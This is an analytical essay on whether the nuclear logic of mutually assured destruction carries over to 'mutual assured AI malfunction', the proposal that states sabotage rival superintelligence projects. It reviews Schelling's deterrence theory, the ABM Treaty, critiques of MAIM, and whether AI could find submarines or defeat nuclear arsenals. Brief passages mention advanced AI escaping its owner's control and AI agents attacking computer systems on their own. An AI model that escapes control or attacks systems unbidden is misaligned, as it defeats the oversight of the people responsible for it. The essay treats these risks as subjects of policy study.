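# Does the Logic of Mutually Assured Destruction Apply to AI?

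## Deterrence, prevention and mutually assured destruction

Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each of two states could destroy the other even if the other struck first. The term comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons but neither fired one at the other. A common explanation is that MAD deterred both sides, since attacking would have amounted to suicide.

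Advanced AI has revived the argument. Governments and companies are spending heavily on systems that might give their owner a large economic or military lead, and some strategists expect rivals to wreck such a project rather than accept the result. The best-known version, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), takes its name and part of its reasoning from MAD. Whether that reasoning applies to AI depends on what MAD required, which was more than the slogan suggests. Nuclear deterrence needed particular kinds of weapons in particular places, and for some years neither side could be sure it had them.

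### The vocabulary of threats

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect to lose more than they gain. The Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* names two main kinds. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hurt the actor afterwards, as when a government promises to burn an attacker's cities if its own cities are burned. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, for example by laying a minefield across the only road into a country.

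The threat of punishment deters only through the target's expectations, so it depends on credibility, the degree to which the target expects the threat to be carried out. A minefield, by contrast, works on anyone who steps on it, whatever they expected. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), pointed out that some threats are credible without any effort to make them so. Nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

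Schelling also coined the word "compellence" for using a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. One of his examples is from June 1945, when French troops had occupied a strip of northern Italy and refused to leave. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the French then pulled out.

Schelling explained why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A side that deters can make its threat and wait indefinitely. A side that compels has to move first and set a deadline, because a demand without one can go unmet indefinitely. "Go back" is also a less clear instruction than "stop where you are", because it leaves open how far. The target also needs a believable assurance that the pressure will end once it complies, or it has no reason to give in. A demand that an opponent stop something already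 in progress shares most of these difficulties, even if the government making it calls it deterrence. Schelling noted that "none at all" is an obvious stopping point for spy flights but an unclear one for subversion, which is complex and hard to observe. A demand that a rival halt an AI programme already under way would be compellence in this sense.

Two more terms concern attacks that governments regard as self-defence. Preemption means striking first because the enemy is about to attack. The standard example is the summer of 1914. In a passage reproduced by the blog Isegoria (2026), Schelling described how railways and army reserves meshed into a machinery of mobilisation that was difficult and dangerous to stop once it had started. A general who saw trains moving on the other side of the border had reason to move first.

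Prevention means striking a rival now because it will be too strong later. *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives the example of British talk of "Copenhagening" rival fleets, which meant destroying or seizing them in harbour before they became a danger, as Britain had done to the Danes in 1807. A preemptive attacker acts on signs of an attack in the coming hours or days, while a preventive attacker acts on a forecast, which is easier to get wrong. A state that bombs a laboratory because of what it may build in three years is acting preventively.

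### When a threat deters

The core of the theory fits in one line. Let *G* be the gain that a state expects from some act, *D* the damage it would suffer from retaliation, and *p* the chance that the retaliation comes. The threat deters when

*p* × *D* > *G*.

Suppose a government values conquering a neighbour at 10 and expects damage of 100 if the neighbour retaliates. If it thinks the chance of retaliation is 50 percent, the expected damage is 50, so it does not attack. Any probability above 10 percent would deter it. A threat can therefore work without being certain, or even likely, as long as the damage is large enough. *The Anatomy of Deterrence* (1959) likewise argues that total war need not be certain to end in ruin, because a large chance of ruin is enough to deter.

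Now suppose that the attacker can strike the neighbour's weapons first and destroy 95 percent of them. If damage falls in proportion, *D* drops from 100 to 5. Even if the neighbour is sure to fire everything it has left, a cost of 5 is less than a gain of 10, and the attack pays. The neighbour owns exactly as many weapons as before. It has simply lost the ability to use them second. (Damage would not really fall in proportion, since a handful of thermonuclear bombs on large cities would be a catastrophe for any country. That is why a disarming strike against a big arsenal has to be close to perfect.)

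The formula also leaves something out. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), observed that a state can rationally start a war it does not expect to win, if it believes that the consequences of not fighting are even worse. Japan in 1941 is the usual example. Call the loss that a state expects from holding back *L*. The threat then deters only when

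*p* × *D* > *G* + *L*.

With the first set of numbers, the expected cost is 50 and the gain is 10. If leaders come to believe that they will lose 60 by not acting, the right-hand side rises to 70 and deterrence fails, even though no one's weapons have changed. Much of the argument about AI is about the size of this loss, *L*. Leaders would set *L* very high if they believed that a rival's superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would leave their country helpless.

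### From the American monopoly to submarines

Only the United States had atomic weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, so destruction could not be mutual. Jervis notes that even with this monopoly, the United States did not dare try to liberate Eastern Europe. During the 1950s both sides acquired hydrogen bombs and the aircraft to carry them, and many people concluded that war between them had become unthinkable.

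Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, thought this complacent. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) he called the balance precarious and deterrence "neither assured nor impossible". He worried that an enemy might destroy the American forces before they could retaliate, especially those based near Soviet territory. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* reports that Schelling acknowledged the paper had profoundly influenced him.

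The fullest statement of the idea is in Schelling (1980), *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Schelling compared the bomb with the revolver of the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. Whoever drew first lived, so each man had a reason to draw and knew that the other did too. If both were certain to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. On this account, a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side's first strike could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Weapons that would survive a first strike and could retaliate are called a second-strike capability.

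This changes how one counts weapons. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival. He also worked out a missile duel in which a country needs 100 surviving missiles to make its retaliation terrible enough, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. One shot at every target leaves half of the country's missiles, two shots leave a quarter, and three leave an eighth.

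| Missiles the defender starts with | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over one half | just over 200 |
| 400 | over three quarters | more than 800 |
| 800 | over seven eighths | more than 2,400 |

So the number of weapons an attacker needs grows faster than the defender's arsenal. With small forces, a lead of two or three to one might let a country strike with impunity, while with large forces it might need ten to one. Schelling admitted that the model was greatly simplified (the attacker fires everything at once and cannot check which targets survive), and he did not offer it as a general argument for arms races. But it shows that fewer weapons can make the balance less stable. The small-force case, where a modest lead might be decisive, is the relevant one when people describe a technological race.

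Submarines came closest to removing the pressure to strike first. A missile submarine that nobody can find can still fire after an enemy attack, so its captain and government can afford to wait. Schelling concluded that the United States should perhaps not even want to be the only country with such submarines, because a Soviet leadership that felt safe from an American first strike would have one less reason to launch its own. The US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets found one first, while hoping that no such method existed.

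Schelling recognised that the same logic reverses ordinary moral intuitions. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), he likened two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. Weapons that can only devastate cities give their owner no reason to strike first, while accurate weapons that can destroy missiles in their silos give their owner a reason to do so. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he also noted a practical benefit of secure forces, which "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash.

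By the 1960s American planners called the required capability "assured destruction". According to an article excerpted by History News Network, the doctrine also limited the size of the arsenal, because more bombs added little once the United States could kill much of the Soviet population and destroy its industry. Herman Kahn and other critics disliked the doctrine because it gave up any prospect of victory, which they believed shelters and missile defences could make possible.

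Missile defence over cities lowers *D* in the formula above, even though it seems like the least aggressive thing a country could build. A state that could destroy most enemy missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest would have little to fear from retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles or plan to fire sooner. Schelling distinguished defending people from defending weapons. He thought an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago was a discouraging prospect, but one that guaranteed the survival of a large part of the striking force might be more than enough to deter.

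The two governments wrote something close to this into the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (1972), or ABM Treaty. Each promised not to build a missile defence of its national territory. Each could still defend two sites, its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site, and the United States chose a silo field while the Soviet Union chose Moscow. The preamble justifies the limits as a way to slow the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. By accepting them, both governments agreed to leave most of their own people exposed to missile attack, though the preamble does not state this explicitly.

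The treaty also committed each side to use its own technical means to check the other's compliance, and not to interfere with the other side's means of doing the same. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew the following June, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

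### The conditions behind MAD

Mutually assured destruction depended on at least six conditions, not just powerful bombs. The Cold War rivals met some of these conditions better than others.

1. An unmistakable trigger. Nobody would mistake a nuclear attack on Washington or Moscow for something else. Smaller provocations were less clear, and there governments leaned on visible lines such as borders. Schelling argued that a line like this has authority because both sides expect it to matter.
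2. Warning. Radar, and later satellites, offered some minutes of notice. This mattered most for forces that might not survive an attack, and submarines made it less urgent.
3. Attribution, meaning knowledge of who attacked. With two main nuclear powers this was mostly easy. Even so, Schelling cited work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a mischievous third party could set two others at war through an act of "ambiguous authorship".
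4. Surviving forces. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, treats this as the true source of the nuclear peace. His complaint about MAIM is that it turns the logic upside down, because it would make first strikes a standing policy.
5. Near-certain damage. Cities cannot hide or move, and the ABM Treaty kept them undefended.
6. Shared understanding of all this. It was not enough for the United States to have a secure force. Soviet leaders had to know that it did, and Americans had to know that they knew, or else either side might still fear a first strike and try to get in ahead of it.

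The last condition made some secrets dangerous to keep. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "open skies" safeguards against surprise attack. Schelling saw the proposal as recognition that a country not planning such an attack benefits when its enemy can see that it isn't.

### How much of the peace MAD explains

No two great powers have fought a major war since 1945, and Jervis called so long a peace among the strongest states unprecedented. But nuclear weapons may not be the reason. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that they were "essentially irrelevant", because modern societies had less to gain from war and the Second World War had already shown how destructive conventional weapons could be. He accepted that nuclear war may be more frightening, but thought the prospect of another large conventional war was enough to deter almost anyone.

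Jervis based his reply on what he called "mutual kill". The Second World War destroyed the regimes that started it, but most Germans and Japanese survived, many later prospered, and the Allies won. In a conventional war, one side can at least hope to gain, perhaps quickly, as Germany did in 1940 and Israel in 1967. A slow war also leaves time to negotiate before the losses become unbearable. Nuclear war threatens both sides with ruin within days or hours. Jervis concluded that this prospect explains why the superpowers handled their crises so carefully, and why Kennedy accepted a compromise over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

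Jervis seems to have the better argument about the fall itself. But he agreed with Mueller that the Soviet Union was basically a satisfied power and that leaders as reckless as Hitler are rare. He added that even secure second-strike forces on both sides might fail to keep the peace between states that strongly want to change the status quo, because people who find a situation intolerable tend to persuade themselves that they can change it. If he is right, MAD held between rivals who had comparatively little reason to test it.

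Mutually assured destruction also failed to deter many smaller conflicts. Jervis cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox", in which smaller uses of force can become safer because all-out war is too dangerous for either side. The Soviet Union and China, both nuclear powers, skirmished on their border. China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and Syria nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights in 1973. Strategic stability can coexist with a lot of violence below the nuclear threshold, and sabotage would normally fall well below it.

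Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said decades after the Cuban missile crisis that luck had prevented nuclear war in 1962. At the height of the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error, and Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". Jervis reads the episode as evidence that fear of losing control made leaders careful. It could also show that careful leaders still depended on luck, since Kennedy's caution did not keep the plane on course. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm and told his superiors.

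The absence of nuclear war does not settle how safe MAD has been. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the odds of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet test without one would be about 46 percent. If the chance had been 0.1 percent, the odds would be about 93 percent. Peace is only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, so it is weak evidence that MAD was fairly safe rather than dangerous and lucky. Anyone who recommends copying MAD because it worked is assuming that it was fairly safe.

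### What an AI project consists of

The targets in an AI race differ from the cities, airfields, silos and submarines that nuclear strategists threatened. A frontier AI project, which builds the most capable systems of its day, needs data centres, which are large buildings full of computers that need a lot of electricity and cooling. The computers run on specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or manufacture the best ones. To make a new model, a developer runs thousands of these chips together for weeks or months in a process called training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well.

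Those numbers, the model's weights, are the finished product. They are stored in computer files, so a thief can copy them without depriving the owner of them, and an owner with copies elsewhere still has the model if a building is destroyed. The project also needs research staff, who know which experiments failed and how to build the next version. Their knowledge survives the loss of any one machine.

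An opponent could therefore bomb a project's data centre or cut its power, withhold chips, corrupt a training run, steal the weights, or lure away or harm the researchers. Mazarr refers to hundreds of AI-related targets in the United States and in China. None of these targets can strike back as a missile submarine can, so the victim would have to retaliate with something else in its arsenal.

Unlike warheads, trained models can also take actions that no person chose. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth points out that Cold War models of strategy all describe people deciding what to do with a technology, whereas AI agents have already attacked computer systems on their own.

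## The proposal for mutual sabotage of AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. They argued that great powers would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter states from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

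In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt imagined that Beijing had overtaken the American laboratories and was close to a superintelligence that could keep improving itself. The United States would be in danger whether or not Beijing could control the system, so Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. They expected the same reasoning about an American project from Xi Jinping and from Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of building such a system first.

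### Six premises

Hendrycks and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, but it needs six.

1. If one state alone had superintelligence, or built it and lost control of it, its rivals' survival would be in danger.
2. The rivals' leaders will believe this while there is still time to act.
3. They will be able to see the dangerous project.
4. They will be able to disable it.
5. They would do so, despite the risk of war.
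6. The racing state will foresee this and hold back.

The first five premises lead only to sabotage. Without the sixth, rivals would attack each other's data centres and nobody would be deterred.

Premise 1 covers two dangers. The leading state might keep control of its superintelligence and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that not even a nuclear-armed rival could resist. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that American promises to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Or the leading state might lose control of its superintelligence, which even its allies would have reason to fear.

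What matters for the balance of power is the gap between the leader's AI and everyone else's, and that gap could widen quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja think the likeliest cause is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They call this "intelligence recursion". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, which does not sound decisive. But Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a country that automated its research six months late would find the leader five years of ordinary research further on. (Strategists disagree about whether even that would be enough to overcome a nuclear arsenal.)

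Premise 2 is that leaders will believe the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already have a mandate to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. This is a good reason to think that some officials would notice the danger, but a weaker reason to think that a president would believe them.

The case for premises 3 and 4, that rivals can see the project and disable it, rests on how frontier AI is built today. Hendrycks and Khoja describe data centres that hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and effort from the race. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence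 Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

Premise 5 is that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project even if the rival had nuclear weapons. It might, if its leaders thought the loss from holding back (*L* in the inequality given earlier) was so great that a serious risk of war no longer deterred them. Under MAIM, then, the threat of sabotage can deter the race only if the victim's nuclear weapons do not deter the sabotage.

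Premise 6 can fail even if the other five hold, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *V* be the value that a state puts on winning the race, *C* the cost of trying, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project. If sabotage does nothing worse than end the project, racing still pays when

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C*.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *C* is 20. The state then holds back only if it thinks sabotage has more than an 80 percent chance of working. In the nuclear example, a chance of retaliation just above 10 percent was enough, because the damage was ten times the gain. Sabotage takes away little beyond what the state would give up by stopping. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes the same objection, that a state loses its programme whether it halts or a rival wrecks it.

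A physical attack would do the racing state more harm than the loss of its project, since it might kill people and start a war. If that extra harm were counted as 80, any chance of a successful attack above about 44 percent would deter the state from racing. The extra harm makes the threat stronger, but relying on it makes MAIM depend on the kind of attack that leaders would be most reluctant to order.

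Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that kept racing. Its leaders might choose slower and safer methods of research, or divert money from AI to protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would keep racing regardless of the consequences. The first part of this reply seems right, but it is a large concession, because a rival that is still racing, only more slowly, has not been deterred.

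### The ladder and its upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with mild measures and move to harsher ones if these fail. Their escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres and their power supply to wider hostilities against the state itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that they treat physical attack as a last resort. It also argues that if AI projects became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

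Hendrycks and Khoja say the ladder also gives a state a way to communicate when all others have failed, because a first act of sabotage shows the rival that it has crossed a line. By that point the project is already running, so the sabotage is compellence rather than deterrence, with the difficulties that Schelling described.

The paper does not assume that this arrangement will look after itself. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to:

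- make the ladder clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war;
- build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people;
- let rivals see enough of their AI projects to tell ordinary work from a bid for dominance;
- leave those projects unhardened, so that sabotage remains possible.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that transparency could begin with each side spying on the other and later include AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They expect fear of sabotage to give states a reason to accept such inspections, which most governments would otherwise be slow to do.

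The advice against hardening resembles the ABM Treaty, under which the two superpowers left most of their people exposed to missiles. But both also took great care to protect the weapons they would use to retaliate. Under MAIM, each state would leave the AI it was trying to build exposed, and would have to trust that its rivals could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means strengthening a country's own AI industry and chip supply. In practice, MAIM also conflicts with nonproliferation, which requires good security. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that a sabotage regime needs security strong enough to keep AI from non-state actors but weak enough for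 rival governments to look inside and interfere. That range is narrow, and it shifts as hackers get better. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that anyone who favours MAIM should therefore want developers to deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the United States should deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

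### The strategies it rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as better than three other strategies. One is to put no restraint on AI developers. They object that capable AI would then spread to people who want to use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Another option is a voluntary moratorium, in which states agree to halt AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja object mainly that nobody could enforce it, and they doubt that rivals would keep such a promise. They explain that a wary state would want a reliable way to detect and prevent cheating before it agreed to anything, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to meet that condition.

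The remaining strategy is for a government to seek a monopoly on superintelligence by gathering its best researchers and computers into one project and trying to get there first. According to MAIM, rivals will attack such a project. A government that started one would be betting that its rivals could not detect it, could not stop it, or would not dare to try.

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared four similar scenarios. The institute is a nonprofit that considers human extinction the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and both researchers favour an internationally enforced halt. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as high for an American national project and for today's light regulation, medium for a world of mutual sabotage threats, and low for a halt. They rated the risk of war as high for both the sabotage scenario and the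 national project. These ratings are judgements and may reflect the researchers' preference for a halt, but they suggest that MAIM would slow AI development at the risk of constant danger of attack.

### Whether MAIM is a form of MAD

Unlike MAD, which deters by threatening punishment, MAIM deters mainly by denial. Rivals would disable an AI project before it could hurt them, and a state holds back from racing because it expects its project to fail.

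A government with hidden submarines can therefore wait, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds. Mazarr warns that a side which reached superintelligence before it was hit could block the attack and so nullify the other's whole strategy. This brings back the pressure to strike early that secure nuclear forces had reduced, and it is the most serious part of his charge that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. He proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each disperses and protects its own and keeps many ways to retaliate.

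Wildeford and Delaney identified seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and judged that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM have it? | Wildeford and Delaney's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | No | AI advances by small steps |
| A visible attack | No | States may hide projects or misjudge their danger |
| A known attacker | No | AI could imitate another country's methods |
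| Retaliation that survives a first strike | Unclear | Nobody knows what AI-enabled attacks could disable |
| Retaliation that succeeds | Unclear | The owner could rebuild or move the project |
| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear | Advanced AI might escape its owner |
| Shared understanding | No | Few governments think in these terms yet |

The table mixes sabotage of AI projects with attacks by AI systems, which are the subject of the row on the known attacker. A commenter under the article, who appears to have contributed to the original paper, pointed out that MAIM concerns only the sabotage of projects. A missile strike on a data centre would be easy to attribute, and a state whose project had just failed could still sabotage its rival's.

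Hendrycks and Khoja go further and reject the comparison itself. They call the likeness to MAD a "pedagogical parallel" and say the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI. In their account, MAD relies on retaliation, whereas under MAIM states disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They compare this preemption to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a government that expects someone to sabotage its project has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur is.

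This answers part of the objection, since a minefield works without a second strike and without anyone knowing who laid it. But the reply on attribution holds only if sabotage serves purely as an obstacle. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival recognises the warning. Training runs can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as software faults. A government that cannot tell sabotage from a fault, or Chinese sabotage from Russian, does not know whose line it has crossed or with whom to negotiate.

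Disabling a laboratory because its AI might later make its owner unbeatable is also better described as prevention than preemption, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself uses the phrase "preventive sabotage". The difference matters because a preventive attacker is more likely to look like the aggressor. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the bid for total dominance is the aggression and the sabotage is self-defence. That answer could persuade governments that already believe premise 1, but it would persuade few others.

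Hendrycks and his co-authors also helped create the confusion, and readers had some reason to take MAIM for a theory of retaliation. The paper's abstract describes MAIM as "a deterrence regime resembling nuclear mutual assured destruction". In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". Perhaps they meant only a hostile response to the project, which would be consistent with the later reply.

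Hendrycks and Khoja also defend MAIM by noting that MAD succeeded even though its assumptions came under strain. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because we cannot tell from the absence of nuclear war whether MAD was safe or lucky. They argue more convincingly that MAIM has to work only for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with reliable verification. A regime with a modest chance of failure each year is much less dangerous over five years than over seventy, provided that something better replaces it.

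The most important difference between MAIM and MAD is that MAIM has no equivalent of the secure second strike. It is closer to a policy of preventive attack that states hope never to carry out, and past preventive attacks are a better guide to it than nuclear standoffs. Nuclear MAD still matters, because the states most likely to sabotage each other's AI have nuclear weapons, and a saboteur has to consider how the victim might respond.

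### Prediction and recommendation

The term MAIM covers two claims. The descriptive claim is that states will sabotage or threaten rival projects, so that no state reaches superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that states should maintain this arrangement because the alternatives are worse. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurs the two claims, and the commenter who seems to have worked on the paper agreed that it could have been clearer.

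The texts support reading MAIM as both a prediction and a recommendation. In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted that MAIM would become "the default regime" as nations recognised the possibility. The advice on remote data centres and transparency is a recommendation, and the Center for AI Safety's campaign site carries an endorsement saying that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless deny that they are advocating attacks. They can hold all these positions consistently, just as a Cold War planner could want a credible threat and hope never to use it.

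Delaney estimated the prediction's probability by reducing the argument to three steps. He assumed that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gave about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

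These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that steps can each be likely and still be unlikely to all happen. Even if each of the six premises above had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about 53 percent. MAIM could still influence events if only the later premises were false. For example, China might sabotage an American project and delay it by a year without persuading Washington to stop.

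Even if the prediction is unlikely to be true, the recommendation may still be right. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races on alone. The best policy depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad nuclear war would be. It also depends on whether researchers could make superintelligence safe without the extra time a slowdown would provide, and on how much someone prefers a future dominated by the United States to one shared with China. Someone who thinks AI safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks the problem is easy would not.

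The recommendation nevertheless depends partly on the prediction. Critics warn that MAIM could cause attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say the default is "unstructured preemption", and that their measures would make it more orderly. This is a good answer if governments are going to sabotage each other anyway, since clear escalation ladders and remote data centres would then reduce the harm. But if governments would otherwise do nothing, a doctrine of sabotage gives them a plan for attacks they might never have considered.

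The two views lead to opposite policies. On Delaney's account, a government that wants MAIM to work should put its data centres in remote places, leave them open to cyberattack and make its rivals more worried about the race. If it would rather win the race, it should harden its data centres, spread its training runs across many sites and threaten severe retaliation against anyone who interferes.

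## Whether superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence

The first premise of MAIM is that a state with the only superintelligence would endanger its rivals' survival. But several of those rivals have nuclear weapons and could still threaten the leader's cities even if they fell hopelessly behind in AI. The premise therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence could take that ability away.

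The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could overturn nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, September 2025), he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's. Its nuclear forces still make it quite safe from invasion, and American superiority in wealth and weapons has not stopped its nuclear programme. Fearon concludes that even an enormous economic boom driven by AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival unless it could also destroy the rival's weapons in a first strike or defend against them almost perfectly.

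In the most detailed recent case on the other side, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), Pimpale argues that such a strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that a large lead in AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s.

### Finding the weapons

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Two analysts explain why in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

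Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described how AI might help find submarines. Software could combine faint signals from sonar, from the magnetic disturbance a steel hull causes, and from satellite radar images of wakes. Pimpale also suggests using satellites that scan the sea with lasers, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily. Following it would require underwater drones, which still struggle to operate on their own.

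Software cannot change how seawater absorbs radio waves. Drones have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, so covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, some in waters that the enemy patrols. The hunted side can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that technologies that threaten submarines can also protect them. If the oceans did become transparent, Fearon notes, the United States could move missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

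The forecasts differ mainly in how far ahead they look. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, offered a real but incremental improvement. Sanchez saw no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are hard to find today. But *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looks ahead to the 2050s, warns that keeping them hidden may become impossible.

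Mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry nuclear missiles, look like an easier problem for AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign programmers plenty of pictures to train AI on. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it would not need an exact position. Better image analysis would shrink that area, so the attack would need fewer warheads.

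The defender has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy missile trucks, or drive the real ones faster, and in a crisis it could shoot down satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Missile silos cannot move, so the attacker already knows where they are, but it has to hit them before the defender launches. Pimpale suggests the attacker could use submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories, which could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

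### Stopping the missiles or the order to fire

A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to track and hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict their paths faster and perhaps design lighter interceptors. It might also learn to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need data about the decoys, and the enemy decides what to reveal in its missile tests. According to Winter-Levy, American officials were discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

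A missile shield would also not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon observes that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across guarded borders and asks why a desperate state could not do the same with small nuclear bombs.

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to fire. Nuclear command systems include early-warning radars, satellites, command posts and the radio links that carry orders. The American system has more than 150 parts. AI would not help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is destroying it rather than finding it. Winter-Levy thought cyberattack was the most plausible way for AI to matter, but also the hardest to assess.

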